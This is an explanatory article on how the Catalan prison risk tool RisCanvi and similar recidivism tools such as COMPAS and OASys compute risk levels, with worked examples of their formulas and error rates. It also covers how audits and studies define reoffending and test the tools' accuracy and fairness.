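# Algorithmic risk assessment of criminal recidivism: how RisCanvi and similar tools work, and how their accuracy and fairness are tested

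## What recidivism risk tools are and how they are used

A recidivism risk tool estimates how likely a person is to offend again. Prison, probation or parole staff record facts about the person, such as age, past convictions and drug use, and the tool converts them into a score, a percentage or a risk level such as "low" or "high". Recidivism, or reoffending, means a new offence within a set period after release or after the assessment, recorded as an arrest, a conviction or a return to prison, depending on the definition used. Researchers have tried to predict it with statistics for almost a hundred years, according to *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2020). *Efficiency and Fairness in Recurring Data-Driven Risk Assessments of Violent Recidivism* (Karimi-Haghighi and Castillo, 2021) reports that officials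 in more than 44 countries use such tools.

### What goes in and what comes out

The Catalan prison system introduced its own tool, RisCanvi, in 2009 out of concern about violent reoffending by former prisoners. As Karimi-Haghighi and Castillo describe the procedure, several professionals interview the prisoner over several days and code 43 items, including the age at which crime or violence began, drug dependence, antisocial friends and impulsiveness. A computer uses a formula to combine the items into scores for four outcomes: violent reoffending, violence inside prison, self-harm and breaking the terms of prison leave. The tool rates the prisoner as low, medium or high risk for each outcome, and a committee accepts or changes the rating. The official recommendation is to repeat the assessment every six months.

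The items in such a list are either static factors, which cannot change (such as age at first offence or the number of past sentences), or dynamic factors, which can (such as drug use, work, housing and attitudes). According to the March 2026 version of HMPPS's *Risk of Serious Harm Guidance 2020* (2020), the manual of the prison and probation service of England and Wales, static factors typically have the strongest association with reoffending. But treatment cannot change them, so a score built only from static factors gives staff nothing to work on and leaves the prisoner few ways to lower it. Prison Reform Trust's *Offender Management and Sentence Planning* (2018), an information sheet for prisoners, adds acute factors, which can change quickly and make serious offending very likely.

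According to the same HMPPS manual, government analysts compared people who had reoffended with people who had not, and looked for characteristics more common among the reoffenders. They gave each characteristic a weight for each type of offence (alcohol has a large weight for violence, for instance). A formula adds up the weights and converts the sum into an estimated percentage chance of a new proven offence within two years. The analysts then tested the formulas on large samples of people followed for two years in the community. The percentage describes people with similar records and circumstances, and HMPPS acknowledges that it cannot show how a given factor affects one individual. It is also based on recorded sanctions, so it leaves out undetected crime.

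### The decisions that scores inform

In Catalonia the risk level affects temporary leave, the prison regime and treatment. *Violent Behaviour, Treatment and Recidivism* (Capdevila, Marrufo and colleagues, 2022) studied one prison, Quatre Camins, which began sorting people by assessed risk in 2016. Those at low risk went straight to the "third degree", an open regime, while violent offenders at medium or high risk entered a treatment programme. About 30% of the prisoners under the new approach started in the open regime, compared with 4% of a comparison group under the old one. The comparison group was also serving sentences about twice as long, which probably accounts for some of the gap. Risk level was not the only influence on leave, because prosecutors and the supervising court resisted granting it earlier. In both groups the first leave came, on average, a little past the middle of the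 sentence.

American prison and probation services use scores for similar purposes. In the year to June 2025, Wisconsin staff completed 29,181 assessments with COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial tool from Northpointe, now called equivant. According to the Wisconsin Department of Corrections' *Becky Young Recidivism Reduction Annual Report* (2025), the risk level guides who gets a place on a programme and how much of it they receive, how prisoners are classified for security, how closely they are supervised after release, and what happens when someone breaks the rules of supervision.

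Some prison tools predict something other than reoffending after release. Michigan, for example, planned to start testing a new classification system on 1 December 2026 that predicts violence in prison. The classification helps determine how freely prisoners can move and which training is open to them. State officials expect predictions to be about 30% more accurate than before, but Cartwright (2026) points out in *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior* that their announcement does not explain how they arrived at the figure. Accuracy can be measured in several ways, and a tool can improve on one measure while getting worse on another.

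Parole boards weigh the score alongside everything else in the file. VOLS's *Guide for Parole Advocacy* (2025), written for people who represent prisoners in New York, says that the board strongly considers the COMPAS result. Even so, boards often refuse people whom the tool places at low risk. The Vera Institute's *Toward a Fairer Parole Process* reviewed 168 transcripts of hearings that ended in refusal, and in 85% of them the prisoner had low scores for violence and arrest. The sample was not representative and contained no successful applications, so it cannot show how much a low score helps.

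Judges in some places see scores too. When Wang and colleagues surveyed the field in 2020, states including New Jersey, Arizona and Kentucky were using the Public Safety Assessment, a short published score, to inform decisions about release before trial. Scores had played only a minor role in sentencing, because American legal principle ties punishment to past crimes, not future ones. But in the Wisconsin case of Eric Loomis, the sentencing judge received a pre-sentence report that included a COMPAS assessment. According to the judgment reproduced in Open Casebook's *Fairness*, however, Northpointe had designed COMPAS to help corrections staff place and manage offenders and plan their treatment.

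### Four ways of judging risk

In the oldest method, unaided professional judgement, a psychologist or officer interviews the person, reads the file and forms a view. According to the Council of State Governments Justice Center's *Risk Assessment Instruments in Correctional Settings* (2013), this was standard practice for decades before structured tools arrived in the 1970s, and some services still relied on it despite evidence that it is not particularly accurate.

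Actuarial scores replace an assessor's overall impression with fixed items and fixed arithmetic, so two assessors with the same facts reach the same number. An early example is the Salient Factor Score of the United States federal parole board. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *A Comparison of the Federal Sentencing Guidelines Criminal History Category* dates its pilot to 1972, and the board adopted it after successful tests on two further samples of released prisoners. According to the State of Connecticut, the items are prior convictions, prior prison terms of more than 30 days, age at the offence, time since the last imprisonment, whether the person was on probation, on parole or an escapee at the time, and heroin dependence. Unlike in most tools, a higher total means a lower risk. The board grouped the totals into four categories from "very good" to "poor". The copy of the federal parole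 regulations that CustomsMobile last checked in February 2026 still included the score.

The English counterpart is the Offender Group Reconviction Scale (OGRS). Its third version used only age, gender and criminal history (Francis, Humphreys and colleagues, 2009, *OGRS 3*). The government recently renamed the scale the All Reoffending Predictor, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Probation* (McClory-Tiarks, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2026).

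In structured professional judgement, the assessor works through a set list of factors known to bear on risk but decides what they add up to. HMPPS cites OASys, the Offender Assessment System of England and Wales, as an example. Its staff start with the actuarial percentages, then weigh what raises and lowers the risk in the individual case and consider how soon harm might occur before assigning a risk level. A sample case in the manual concerns a man whose score for serious reoffending falls in the medium band, but who has since been fighting in prison and has hidden a makeshift weapon in his cell. The score doesn't include these incidents because neither led to a conviction, but the assessor can consider them, and concludes that serious offending could happen at any time. However, according to the same manual, predictions usually become less accurate when staff override the scores of people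 with a history of domestic abuse.

A new system, Assessing Risks, Needs and Strengths (ARNS), is slowly replacing OASys and was due to take over during 2026. Its sentence-planning part launched nationally in April, according to the UK Government's *Prisons and probation*, but a contract notice published in August, D3 Tenders' *Assess Risk, Needs & Strengths (ARNS) Project* (2026), still described the replacement of OASys as a future event.

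The fourth approach starts from how the service intends to use the assessment. The risk-need-responsivity model, developed by the psychologists Donald Andrews and James Bonta, has three principles. The risk principle is to match the intensity of supervision and treatment to the level of risk, so that most of the effort goes to the people most likely to reoffend. The need principle is to target treatment at the dynamic factors that contribute to a person's offending, called criminogenic needs. The responsivity principle is to fit treatment to the way the person learns, allowing for language, culture and ability.

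A tool built for this model has to measure needs as well as risk. The Level of Service Inventory-Revised (LSI-R) does this by combining dynamic items, such as attitudes and substance use, with static ones. Wang and colleagues listed Delaware, Colorado and Hawaii among its users in 2020. COMPAS, which is still in use, rates eight areas of need from "unlikely" to "highly probable", and in Wisconsin either of the two highest ratings calls for intervention.

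These four headings describe methods, and real tools combine them. OASys includes actuarial scores in a structured judgement. RisCanvi uses a formula to compute risk levels, which a committee can change. At Quatre Camins, it was also the starting point for risk-need-responsivity treatment.

### Base rates, cut-offs and the four possible results

The base rate, a term used when checking any tool's predictions against outcomes, is the share of a group that reoffends within the follow-up period. It depends heavily on what counts as reoffending. Of the people who left Wisconsin's prisons in the year to June 2021, within three years police had rearrested 52.8%, but 36.7% had a new conviction.

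A cut-off is the score at or above which a person falls into a higher risk level. Services choose cut-offs, and the names of the levels have no fixed meaning apart from that choice. HMPPS uses the same four labels for two of its predictors:

| Level | Any violent reoffending within two years | Serious reoffending within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0–29% | below 1% |
| Medium | 30–59% | 1–2.99% |
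| High | 60–79% | 3–6.89% |
| Very high | 80–99% | 6.9% and above |

A man with a 25% chance of some violent offence is "low risk" on the first scale, while a man with a 5% chance of a serious offence is "high risk" on the second, even though about 95 of every 100 people with his score will have no such offence proven against them in the two years. The label makes sense only when compared with the base rate. In June 2023, the average score for serious reoffending among people under supervision in the community was about 1.6%.

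Suppose a service releases 1,000 people, 390 of whom it has labelled high risk, and 300 of the 1,000 reoffend, a base rate of 30%. These numbers are invented, but they represent ordinary performance for a tool of this kind.

| | Reoffended | Did not reoffend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled high risk | 180 (true positives) | 210 (false positives) | 390 |
| Not labelled high risk | 120 (false negatives) | 490 (true negatives) | 610 |
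| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

"Positive" here means only that the person received the high-risk label. Three rates come out of the table, each with a different group underneath the fraction line:

- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share labelled high risk among people who did not reoffend: 210 / 700 = 30%.
- The false negative rate (FNR) is the share not labelled high risk among people who did reoffend: 120 / 300 = 40%.
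- The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share who reoffended among people labelled high risk: 180 / 390 = 46%.

The first and the third are easy to confuse. The FPR of 30% is the share of people who did not reoffend but were labelled high-risk (210 of 700). The share of high-risk labels that turned out wrong is 54% (210 of 390). It is higher because far more people did not reoffend than did, so even 30% of them make up over half of those labelled high-risk. The label is still informative, since 46% of the people who received it reoffended, against 20% of those who did not receive it (120 of 610).

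The overall share of correct labels is a poor measure of quality. The tool was right about 180 + 490 = 670 people, or 67%. A service that labelled nobody high risk would have been right about 700, but would not have learned whom to supervise or treat. The two kinds of error also do different harm. A false positive may lead to a prisoner being denied leave or parole, while a false negative often means there is a new victim.

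Researchers mainly study how well these tools' scores predict reoffending and whether the errors fall evenly on different groups, such as foreigners and nationals or black and white defendants. When the Ministry of Justice rechecked the tools used in England and Wales, it tested whether they gave the right reoffending rates for groups of people and whether they could tell high-risk individuals from low-risk ones. A score can pass one of these tests and fail the other. To check whether errors fall evenly, researchers calculate the error rates separately for each group and compare them. Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) made this question famous in *Machine Bias*, which charged COMPAS with bias against black defendants because its false positive and false negative rates were unequal. Northpointe rejected the charge.

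## How RisCanvi turns an assessment into a risk level

In RisCanvi, prison staff complete an assessment, and formulas turn their answers into risk levels for five outcomes. The most detailed public account of the formulas is the official audit, Dribia Data Research's *Informe Tiresias* (2024). Dribia's analysts read the source code, rebuilt the formulas and compared their results with the ratings in the prison records.

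### Origins and revisions

Spanish prison law bases a prisoner's regime on progress in treatment rather than time served, so staff must judge each person individually. Singh and Castillo (2026) note in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* that the 1979 prison law also requires a "probability judgment" about the person's future behaviour as release approaches.

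Catalonia took over its prisons from the Spanish state in 1984. In 2007, after the release of a man convicted of several rapes caused public alarm, it set up a commission on preventing reoffending in serious crimes. The commission's 2008 report recommended a single technical procedure for assessing risk, for courts, prisons and police to share. The justice department's research and training centre then developed RisCanvi with a private consultancy and a University of Barcelona research group on violence. This history comes from *El uso del RisCanvi en la toma de decisiones penitenciarias* (Alemán Aróstegui, 2023), a legal study that draws on the tool's official manual and 20 interviews with prison staff, officials, judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers.

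The developers started with more than 100 candidate items and, according to Singh and Castillo, chose among them by testing which were statistically related to the outcomes and by asking experts. The 2009 version covered self-directed violence, violence in prison, violent recidivism and breach of sentence conditions, such as the terms of leave. In 2011 the university group changed the cut-offs but kept the weights. A revision in 2017 added general recidivism as a fifth outcome and replaced the formula for breach. The consultancy Kernel Analytics externally reviewed the tool that year. The new formulas did not go into use until June 2019, as version 3.

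Prisons under the central Spanish government use older risk tables, dating from 1995, that estimate only the risk of breach. Staff use them only when a prisoner might get leave. In Catalonia, staff repeatedly assess everyone in prison, including people awaiting trial.

### From interviews to coded items

Singh and Castillo found gaps of more than the recommended six months between assessments in most prisoners' records. Some decisions require an assessment regardless of this schedule. Staff told Alemán Aróstegui that the prison's board cannot assign a prisoner's first regime, move a prisoner to a stricter or more open one, grant leave or propose conditional release without a RisCanvi result, and that it postpones cases that lack one.

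Many prisoners first go through the screening version, which has 10 yes-or-no items and rates the person as high or low risk for each outcome. A high rating on any outcome leads to the complete version for all five. Staff can also move to the complete version on a specific recommendation, and some people, such as those whose main offence was violent, go straight to it under the protocol. A prisoner wrongly rated low on every outcome can miss the complete version, which might have corrected the mistake, so Dribia Data Research focused on false negatives when it checked the screening version for bias.

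Between 2010 and 2021, staff carried out 70,270 screening assessments and 104,604 complete ones. The records also contain 45,798 exit assessments, but without answers to the items. The complete version has become more common over the years, though its use varies by prison. Lledoners mostly uses it, for instance, while Brians 1 mostly uses the screening version.

The complete version has 43 items and adds a medium risk level. Four professionals collect the information. A psychologist is responsible for 14 items, a jurist (the team's legal specialist) for 13, and an educator and a social worker for 8 each. They interview the prisoner, read the file and talk to prison officers or the family. For each item they write a short note of the relevant facts, which the manual calls "evidence".

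Interpreting the evidence is a separate step, led by a senior staff member called the validator. According to the manual, the whole team should take part. They mark each item as present, absent or "?", which means probably present. The computer calculates the scores only after the items are marked.

The items fall into three groups. The table uses Singh and Castillo's division into static and dynamic items, with some names shortened.

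| Group | Static items (20) | Dynamic items (23) |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal and prison record | Violent main offence; age at main offence; intoxication during it; injured victims; length of sentence; history of violence; age when crime or violence began; increase in frequency, severity or variety of crimes; disciplinary proceedings; escapes; return to a stricter regime | Uninterrupted time in prison; conflicts with other prisoners; non-compliance with court measures; breaches of leave |
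| Personal and social circumstances | Childhood maladjustment; problems in employment; criminal history in family of origin; problematic upbringing | Distance between home and prison; education; lack of money; no viable plans; lack of family and social support; criminal friends; membership of a social risk group; prominent criminal role; victim of gender violence (women only); current family burdens |
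| Clinical and personality factors | Severe mental disorder; promiscuous sexual behaviour or paraphilia; personality disorder related to anger; self-harm; low intelligence | Drug abuse; alcohol abuse; limited response to treatment; poor coping with stress; pro-criminal attitudes; recklessness; impulsivity; hostility; irresponsibility |

Some items classed as "dynamic" are outside the prisoner's control. Uninterrupted time in prison, for example, only grows as the sentence goes on. The list also contains no protective factors, which are characteristics that count in the person's favour. A supportive family can at most prevent the item "lack of family and social support" from applying.

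Two assessors using the same fixed arithmetic can get different numbers if they code the facts differently. Alemán Aróstegui interviewed ten members of assessment teams at two prisons, and almost all of them found some items ambiguous. When a prisoner arrived from another team, they sometimes rewrote evidence that was up to date because they interpreted the item differently. One jurist explained that several answers depend on which conviction counts as the main offence. It should be the most serious one, but for some prisoners assessors can disagree about which one that is. Two interviewees said that staff sometimes word the evidence to make a particular rating more likely.

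In the interviews, all but one of the team members said that the validator usually rates the items alone because the team has no time to meet. Validators generally do not know the prisoner, and the two Alemán Aróstegui interviewed, a psychologist and a jurist, found it easier to rate items from their own field. Some staff interview the prisoner for the first assessment but not always for later ones. The interviews covered ten people at two prisons, so they cannot establish how common these problems are across Catalonia, but officials at the department that oversees the tool confirmed that teams generally do not rate the items together, although their instructions require it.

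The computer's risk levels are only a proposal, and the professionals have the final word on what goes into the prisoner's file.

### The weighted sum

RisCanvi uses two kinds of formula. For violent recidivism, violence in prison and self-directed violence, it was still using a weighted sum from 2010 when Dribia Data Research did its audit. A team led by Antonio Andrés Pueyo, of the University of Barcelona, had designed it. Experts decided how many points each answer should be worth, and the score is simply the total:

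score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x is 1 if the prisoner has the corresponding characteristic and 0 if not, and each w is that characteristic's weight. The formula ignores any characteristic with a weight of zero. Originally, each of the two versions had a separate set of weights for each of the four outcomes, which made eight formulas.

Besides the risk items, the weighted sum can take four background characteristics into account: sex, age (under 30 or older), nationality (Spanish or foreign) and legal status (sentenced or awaiting trial). Not every formula uses all of them. The audit contains a full set of weights for one formula, the screening score for violence in prison, and applies it to an imaginary prisoner:

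| Input | Answer that counts | Weight | Prisoner's answer | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Sentenced | −3 | Sentenced | −3 |
| History of violence | Yes | 3 | Yes | 3 |
| Problems with conduct in prison | Yes | 3 | No | 0 |
| Problems with drugs or alcohol | Yes | 3 | No | 0 |
| Lack of financial resources | Yes | 2 | Yes | 2 |
| **Total** | | | | **2** |

The cut-off for high risk is 5 points. This prisoner has −3 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 2 = 2, so the rating is low.

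A sentenced prisoner starts at −3 and needs 8 points from the other four items to reach the cut-off. That takes three of them, and any three are enough. Someone awaiting trial starts at 0 and reaches the cut-off with any two. If the prisoner in the example were awaiting trial, the same answers would add up to 5 points, and the rating would be high.

Poverty can also raise a prisoner's rating from low to high. A sentenced prisoner with a history of violence and a drug problem, but no conduct problems in prison, has −3 + 3 + 3 = 3 points and is rated low risk. If the prisoner also lacks money, the total rises to 5 and the rating to high. In the screening version, however, a high rating only means that staff go on to the complete assessment.

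This formula uses legal status but not sex, age or nationality. The audit does not include the full weights for the other formulas, so it does not show whether, for example, the violent recidivism formula adds points for being a foreigner.

In the complete version, the value of a "?" answer depends on the item. In the formula for self-directed violence, a "?" for drug abuse adds 3 points, the same as a "yes". A "?" for past self-harm adds nothing, the same as a "no", although self-harm is the behaviour the score is meant to predict.

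With a weighted sum, anyone who has the weights and the answers can check a rating by hand, and the designers can set the weights without a large set of records about who later reoffended. But different experts might choose different weights, and updating them requires another expert study. Dribia Data Research considered this the main weakness of the weighted sum, because nobody had fully revised the weights in the twelve years since 2010. The scores are also only points, so a total of 2 does not correspond to any particular chance of violence.

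### The logistic regression

For general recidivism and breach of sentence conditions, RisCanvi uses a logistic regression, the method that Dribia Data Research attributes to the formulas specified in 2017 and deployed in 2019. It also starts with a weighted sum, usually written with a constant b₀:

z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

The weights in this case come from data, not from expert opinion. A computer takes the records of past prisoners, including whether each one reoffended, and searches for the weights that make the prediction errors as small as possible. The logistic function then converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1:

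p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If z is 0, p is 0.5. Large negative values of z bring p close to 0, and large positive values bring it close to 1. Suppose an item has a hypothetical weight of 0.7. The item raises p from about 0.12 to 0.21 for someone whose other answers give z = −2, and from 0.50 to about 0.67 for someone whose other answers give z = 0. The increase in p differs, but the odds, p / (1 − p), roughly double in both cases.

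Because p always rises with z, the logistic function never changes the order in which a formula ranks people, and any cut-off on p has an exact equivalent on z. The important difference between the two kinds of formula is therefore where their weights come from. RisCanvi transforms the logistic score again before applying the cut-offs, so the final figure is not necessarily a probability.

In the complete version, uninterrupted time in prison and level of education have the most weight for general recidivism. Neither was among the ten most important items in a newer model that Dribia Data Research trained as a possible replacement. The weights and cut-offs in RisCanvi's formulas had not changed since May 2017. The weights may reflect patterns in the data from that time, but nobody can check this properly because the analysts found no record of which data the developers had used or how they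 had cleaned them. Updating the weights would require new records linking each assessment to what the prisoner did afterwards, but the prison system did not collect these systematically.

RisCanvi uses logistic regression for general recidivism but not for violent recidivism, though some descriptions treat the whole tool as a logistic regression. Singh and Castillo, for example, write that it uses one to predict recidivism risk, and the outcome in their study is closest to general recidivism. The audit is more reliable on this point because its analysts had access to the code as well as the design documents from 2010, 2011 and 2017. Its table comparing the rebuilt formulas with the originals names the wrong method for some outcomes, but its descriptions of the formulas and of how the analysts rebuilt them are consistent.

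Both methods still need cut-offs, and Alemán Aróstegui argues that setting them is a criminal policy decision. Setting a low cut-off prioritizes security, but it means that more people who would not have reoffended will face restrictions.

### The software

Pascual (2021), in *RisCanvi*, reported that supporters valued the consistency the tool brought to decisions, while critics complained that it lacked transparency. The audit found that the software was hard to inspect even for people with official permission. Dribia Data Research began work in October 2022 but did not see the code until the second phase, from June to October 2023.

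The formulas were stored in the prison database as functions written in a database language, with the weights and cut-offs typed directly into the code. There was no technical documentation or separate repository, and the prison service depended on one consultant at an outside supplier for any question or change. The code was also difficult to publish because outsiders could not test the functions without the confidential tables they were connected to.

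The analysts found two differences between the code and the design documents. For the screening score for breach of sentence conditions, the documents set the high-risk cut-off at 3.20, but the code set it at 0.97. If both figures use the same scale, the software was rating more people as high risk than the designers had intended. Even so, none of the screened prisoners who later committed a breach had received a high rating. The audit does not establish how the mismatch arose. The second, smaller difference is that the code rounds numbers to two decimal places, while the documents give three or four.

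To check whether the documents described the working system, the analysts rebuilt all ten current formulas, one for each outcome in each version, and ran them on past assessments. They used the cut-off of 0.97 from the code but kept the unrounded weights. For six of the ten formulas, the risk level differed from the system's in fewer than 1% of cases. The largest discrepancy, about 8%, was for self-directed violence in the complete version. The analysts could not tell whether the cause was in the code or the data because they had no test environment to trace the calculation step by step.

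The published formulas are therefore a good but imperfect guide to the ratings prisoners received. For most outcomes, the differences are too small to matter much in a statistical test, but they could matter to a prisoner who recalculates a score from the documents and gets a different level from the one on file.

Staff who use RisCanvi also see little of how it works. The program shows the risk level but does not make clear which answers contributed most to it. It does not automatically check the evidence against all the other prison records, so it can miss an incident recorded elsewhere in the system.

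Dribia Data Research recommended publishing the code and its documentation, moving the formulas out of the database and setting up a permanent maintenance team. It also proposed an automatic report on accuracy and bias at least every six months. It preferred replacing the formulas with a more modern model, but advised the prison service to at least reconsider the cut-offs if that was impossible.

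### The version in use

It is unclear whether an update announced for 2025 went ahead. Singh and Castillo, who worked with researchers at the Catalan justice department, do not mention one. In 2026 they still describe the operational model as a logistic regression and present the model from the audit only as a recommended replacement. They also report that RisCanvi often lacks up-to-date training data. Their own dataset of about 17,500 releases is 17 times larger than the one used to build the current tool, which implies that the current tool was built on only about 1,000 releases.

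Version 3, from 2019, is the latest revision with a clear public record. It combines expert weights from 2010 with statistical weights from 2017, and according to the audit, its code had not changed since its introduction.

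## What is counted as reoffending

The weights in RisCanvi's logistic regression come from records of former prisoners, and tests of a tool's accuracy compare its ratings with the same kind of records. These records include only what police, courts and prisons noted down, and nobody has a full list of the crimes people commit after leaving prison. A tool that predicts "reoffending" therefore predicts only recorded reoffending.

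### Arrest, conviction and return to prison

Most studies count an arrest, a conviction or a return to prison as reoffending. The choice can greatly change the base rate, as the gap between rearrests and new convictions in Wisconsin showed.

| Recorded event | Main errors | Where unequal treatment can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Arrest | Includes innocent people; omits crimes that police never link to a suspect | Which places and people the police watch |
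| Conviction | Omits the same undetected crimes, as well as dropped cases and cases still in court | Policing, charging decisions, legal defence and verdicts |
| Return to prison | Omits new crimes punished with a fine or community sentence; may include prison terms for old crimes | All of the above, plus sentencing and custody before trial |

Unequal policing affects all three. Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 1,000 former prisoners, and 300 in each commit one new crime. If police catch 50% of the offenders in the first neighbourhood and 30% in the second, the arrest records show base rates of 15% and 9%. A formula fitted to those records would give extra risk points for whatever distinguishes people in the first neighbourhood. Counting only convictions would remove some mistaken arrests, but would still miss the 210 people in the second neighbourhood whom police never caught.

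Singh and Castillo object to using arrests because only a court can establish guilt, and because arrest rates often differ between demographic groups. They also warn of a feedback loop in which officers watch people with high scores more closely and so discover more of those people's offences, and the resulting arrests seem to confirm the scores. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires high-risk systems to reduce this danger. Singh and Castillo cite COMPAS and OASys as tools that rely on arrests, but this is doubtful for OASys, since the HMPPS manual describes its formulas as predicting proven offences.

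Dribia Data Research found three measures of reoffending in the official Catalan data. The narrowest counts a new entry to prison, whether sentenced or awaiting trial, for an offence committed after final release. The second adds community sentences for such offences, and the third counts any new court case after the end of the original sentence. None of the data covers crimes committed during leave, on parole or in an open regime, because the follow-up starts at final release.

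Sources disagree about which event RisCanvi's general recidivism score predicts. After reading the manual, Dribia Data Research judged the second measure to be the closest match. Singh and Castillo write that the labels used to train the tool count only people who were sentenced to prison and went there within five years.

### New prison terms for old crimes

Courts can take years to reach a verdict, so someone may finish one sentence and later return to prison for a crime committed before that sentence began. This happens often enough in Catalonia that CEJFE, the justice department's research centre, published a separate statistical bulletin on it, *Reingrés a presó per causes pendents anteriors* (2023). If researchers counted these returns as recidivism, they would count a tool as wrong for not predicting a crime that had already happened.

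Dribia Data Research removed people who had returned for old cases from its data. Singh and Castillo instead wrote an algorithm that applies the legal rules to each person's record. It needs the release date, the identifier of the case for which the person was in prison, and all the person's other criminal cases. The published version works like this:

1. Skip the case that led to the sentence just served.
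2. If another case ended in a conviction, find the crimes in it that the person committed after release. The date of the earliest one becomes the date of the case.
3. If a court ordered preventive detention, use the day of detention as the date.
4. Skip all other cases, and any case whose date is not after the release date.
5. Find the shortest time between release and a remaining case. If it is less than five years, label the release as recidivism.

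Suppose a man leaves prison on 1 March 2012 after serving a sentence for burglary. In 2013 a court sends him back for a robbery he committed in 2009. The algorithm doesn't count this as reoffending because he committed the robbery before his release. In 2018 another court sends him to prison for a theft he committed on 1 September 2016. The algorithm labels him a recidivist because he committed the theft four and a half years after his release, even though the conviction came after about six.

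The third step is less reliable. It uses the date of detention, so someone who is released and then detained for an older crime would apparently count as a recidivist, but the published steps are condensed and the full program may handle such cases. Using detention also makes the label depend on who is held before trial. If judges detain foreigners more readily than nationals, foreigners will have a higher recorded reoffending rate even if they don't reoffend more often.

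Singh and Castillo developed the rules with justice department researchers who specialise in how sentences are carried out. The researchers checked random samples of the labels and explained the mistakes. Singh and Castillo corrected the rules and repeated the process until the two sets of labels fully agreed. They then compared the algorithm's labels with the existing ones for all releases from 2010 to 2015, and these matched too.

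The match is good evidence that the algorithm follows the department's protocol, but it doesn't account for crimes that never reached a court. The later years also had no complete set of existing labels to check against. Singh and Castillo recommend labelling some cases by hand for periodic tests.

### Catalan base rates

The algorithm labelled 17,542 releases from 2010 to 2019 and counted 39% as recidivism. Other Catalan studies found much lower rates. *Enhancing a Recidivism Prediction Tool With Machine Learning* (Karimi-Haghighi and Castillo, 2021) found that 310 of 2,027 people (15%) had reoffended within two years, 146 of them violently. The Catalan government's official prison recidivism rate of 21.2% comes from *Taxa de reincidència penitenciària 2020* (Capdevila Capdevila, Framis Ferrer and colleagues, 2023), which followed people who left prison in 2015.

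| Group | Event counted | Follow-up | Base rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,027 people assessed in 2010–2013 | Any new offence | Up to 2 years | 15% | Karimi-Haghighi and Castillo |
| The same people | New violent offence | Up to 2 years | 7% | Karimi-Haghighi and Castillo |
| Releases in 2015 | Prison for a new offence | 4–5 years | 21.2% | Catalan government |
| Releases in 2015, audit data | Prison or a community sentence for a new offence | 4–5 years | About 29% | Dribia Data Research |
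| Releases in 2010–2014 | Prison for a new offence | 5 years | 44% | Singh and Castillo |
| Releases in 2019 | Prison for a new offence | 5 years | 29% | Singh and Castillo |

The short follow-up helps explain the 15%, because people had less time to reoffend. The sample was also unusual. Karimi-Haghighi and Castillo started with 7,239 people but dropped nearly two-thirds because their nationality was not recorded. Of the rest, they kept only those who had left prison within nine months of their last assessment and whose outcome was known. They do not say whether an "offence" meant an arrest, a conviction or a return to prison.

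The two rates for 2015 differ at least partly because the audit also counted community sentences. The audit also removed people who had returned for old cases, which probably raised its rate a little by leaving fewer people in the total. Its figure is slightly uncertain because the percentages it prints, 29.86% for reoffenders and 71.14% for everyone else, add up to 101%.

The gap between the official rate and the rate in Singh and Castillo's data is larger. Subtracting the other years from their totals leaves roughly 2,700 recidivists among the 7,484 releases of 2015–2018, or about 36%. The official rate for 2015 is 21.2%, although the two definitions are similar. Singh and Castillo do not discuss the difference, but it is probably because their dataset has a higher share of people likely to reoffend. It contains about 1,750 releases a year, while the official file for 2015 has 3,562 records.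 Every release in their dataset has a complete assessment, which prisoners rated low risk at screening may not receive.

They also don't explain why the rate fell from 44% for the 2010–2014 releases to 29% for those of 2019. At least part of the fall may be real, because the official rate also dropped, from 40.3% in the 2008 study to 30.2% in 2014 and 21.2% in 2020. A shorter follow-up can't explain the last drop, since the 2014 study followed people for about three and a half years on average and the 2020 study for at least four. The Catalan government presents the decline as a sign that its prison model works, but Capdevila Capdevila and colleagues caution against treating the rate as a direct effect of prison policy.

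The pandemic may also have lowered the rate for people released in 2019, since it covered much of their five-year follow-up. Capdevila Capdevila and colleagues ended their follow-up on 31 December 2019 to exclude lockdown. Some later offences by people released in 2019 may also still have been in court when Singh and Castillo collected the data. No published study estimates either effect.

Which group has the higher reoffending rate also depends on the dataset. Foreigners had a lower rate than Spaniards in the 2021 study but a higher one in the 2026 data (42% against 37%). A tool trained on one dataset could therefore learn the opposite pattern from a tool trained on the other. A later section covers whether unequal base rates make a score unfair.

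### Outcomes nobody can observe

A prisoner who never gets leave cannot break its terms. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, where the outcome is known only for people whom an earlier decision allowed out. Dribia Data Research found a recorded breach in the six months after only 0.58% of assessments, and attributed the low figure to how few prisoners had leave or a regime that let them out.

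Suppose a prison assesses 1,000 people and gives leave to 100, of whom six break the terms. The base rate is 0.6% of everyone assessed, but 6% of those who had the opportunity to break the terms. Suppose also that the tool rated 200 of the other 900 as high risk, and staff refused them leave for that reason. In a simple comparison of ratings with outcomes, all 200 count as false positives, though nobody knows how many would have kept to the terms.

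Leaving out the 900 would not solve the problem, because staff chose the other 100 as the people they trusted most. A tool that works well for them may work badly for the people staff kept inside. Parole data have the same problem. Data on final releases are less affected, because most prisoners eventually reach the end of their sentence, but people held longer are also older when they leave.

### Warnings that prevent the outcome

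A correct prediction can look wrong if staff act on it and prevent the outcome. Dribia Data Research tested a new model for self-harm as a possible replacement for RisCanvi's formula. Of the assessments that scored above 0.95, 47% were not followed by any recorded self-harm in the next six months. These count as false alarms, but Dribia pointed out that preventive measures might have protected some of the prisoners.

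The size of this effect is unknown. For example, if 80 of 100 prisoners with very high scores would harm themselves without help, and staff prevent 27 of those cases, the records will show 53 incidents and 47 apparent false alarms, even though only 20 of the warnings were wrong. The records would look the same if only 53 of the 100 would have harmed themselves and staff prevented none, but then all 47 warnings would be wrong. RisCanvi has no access to records of what staff did after a high rating, so researchers cannot tell these situations apart. Dribia Data Research recommended recording the interventions in a system that RisCanvi can use.

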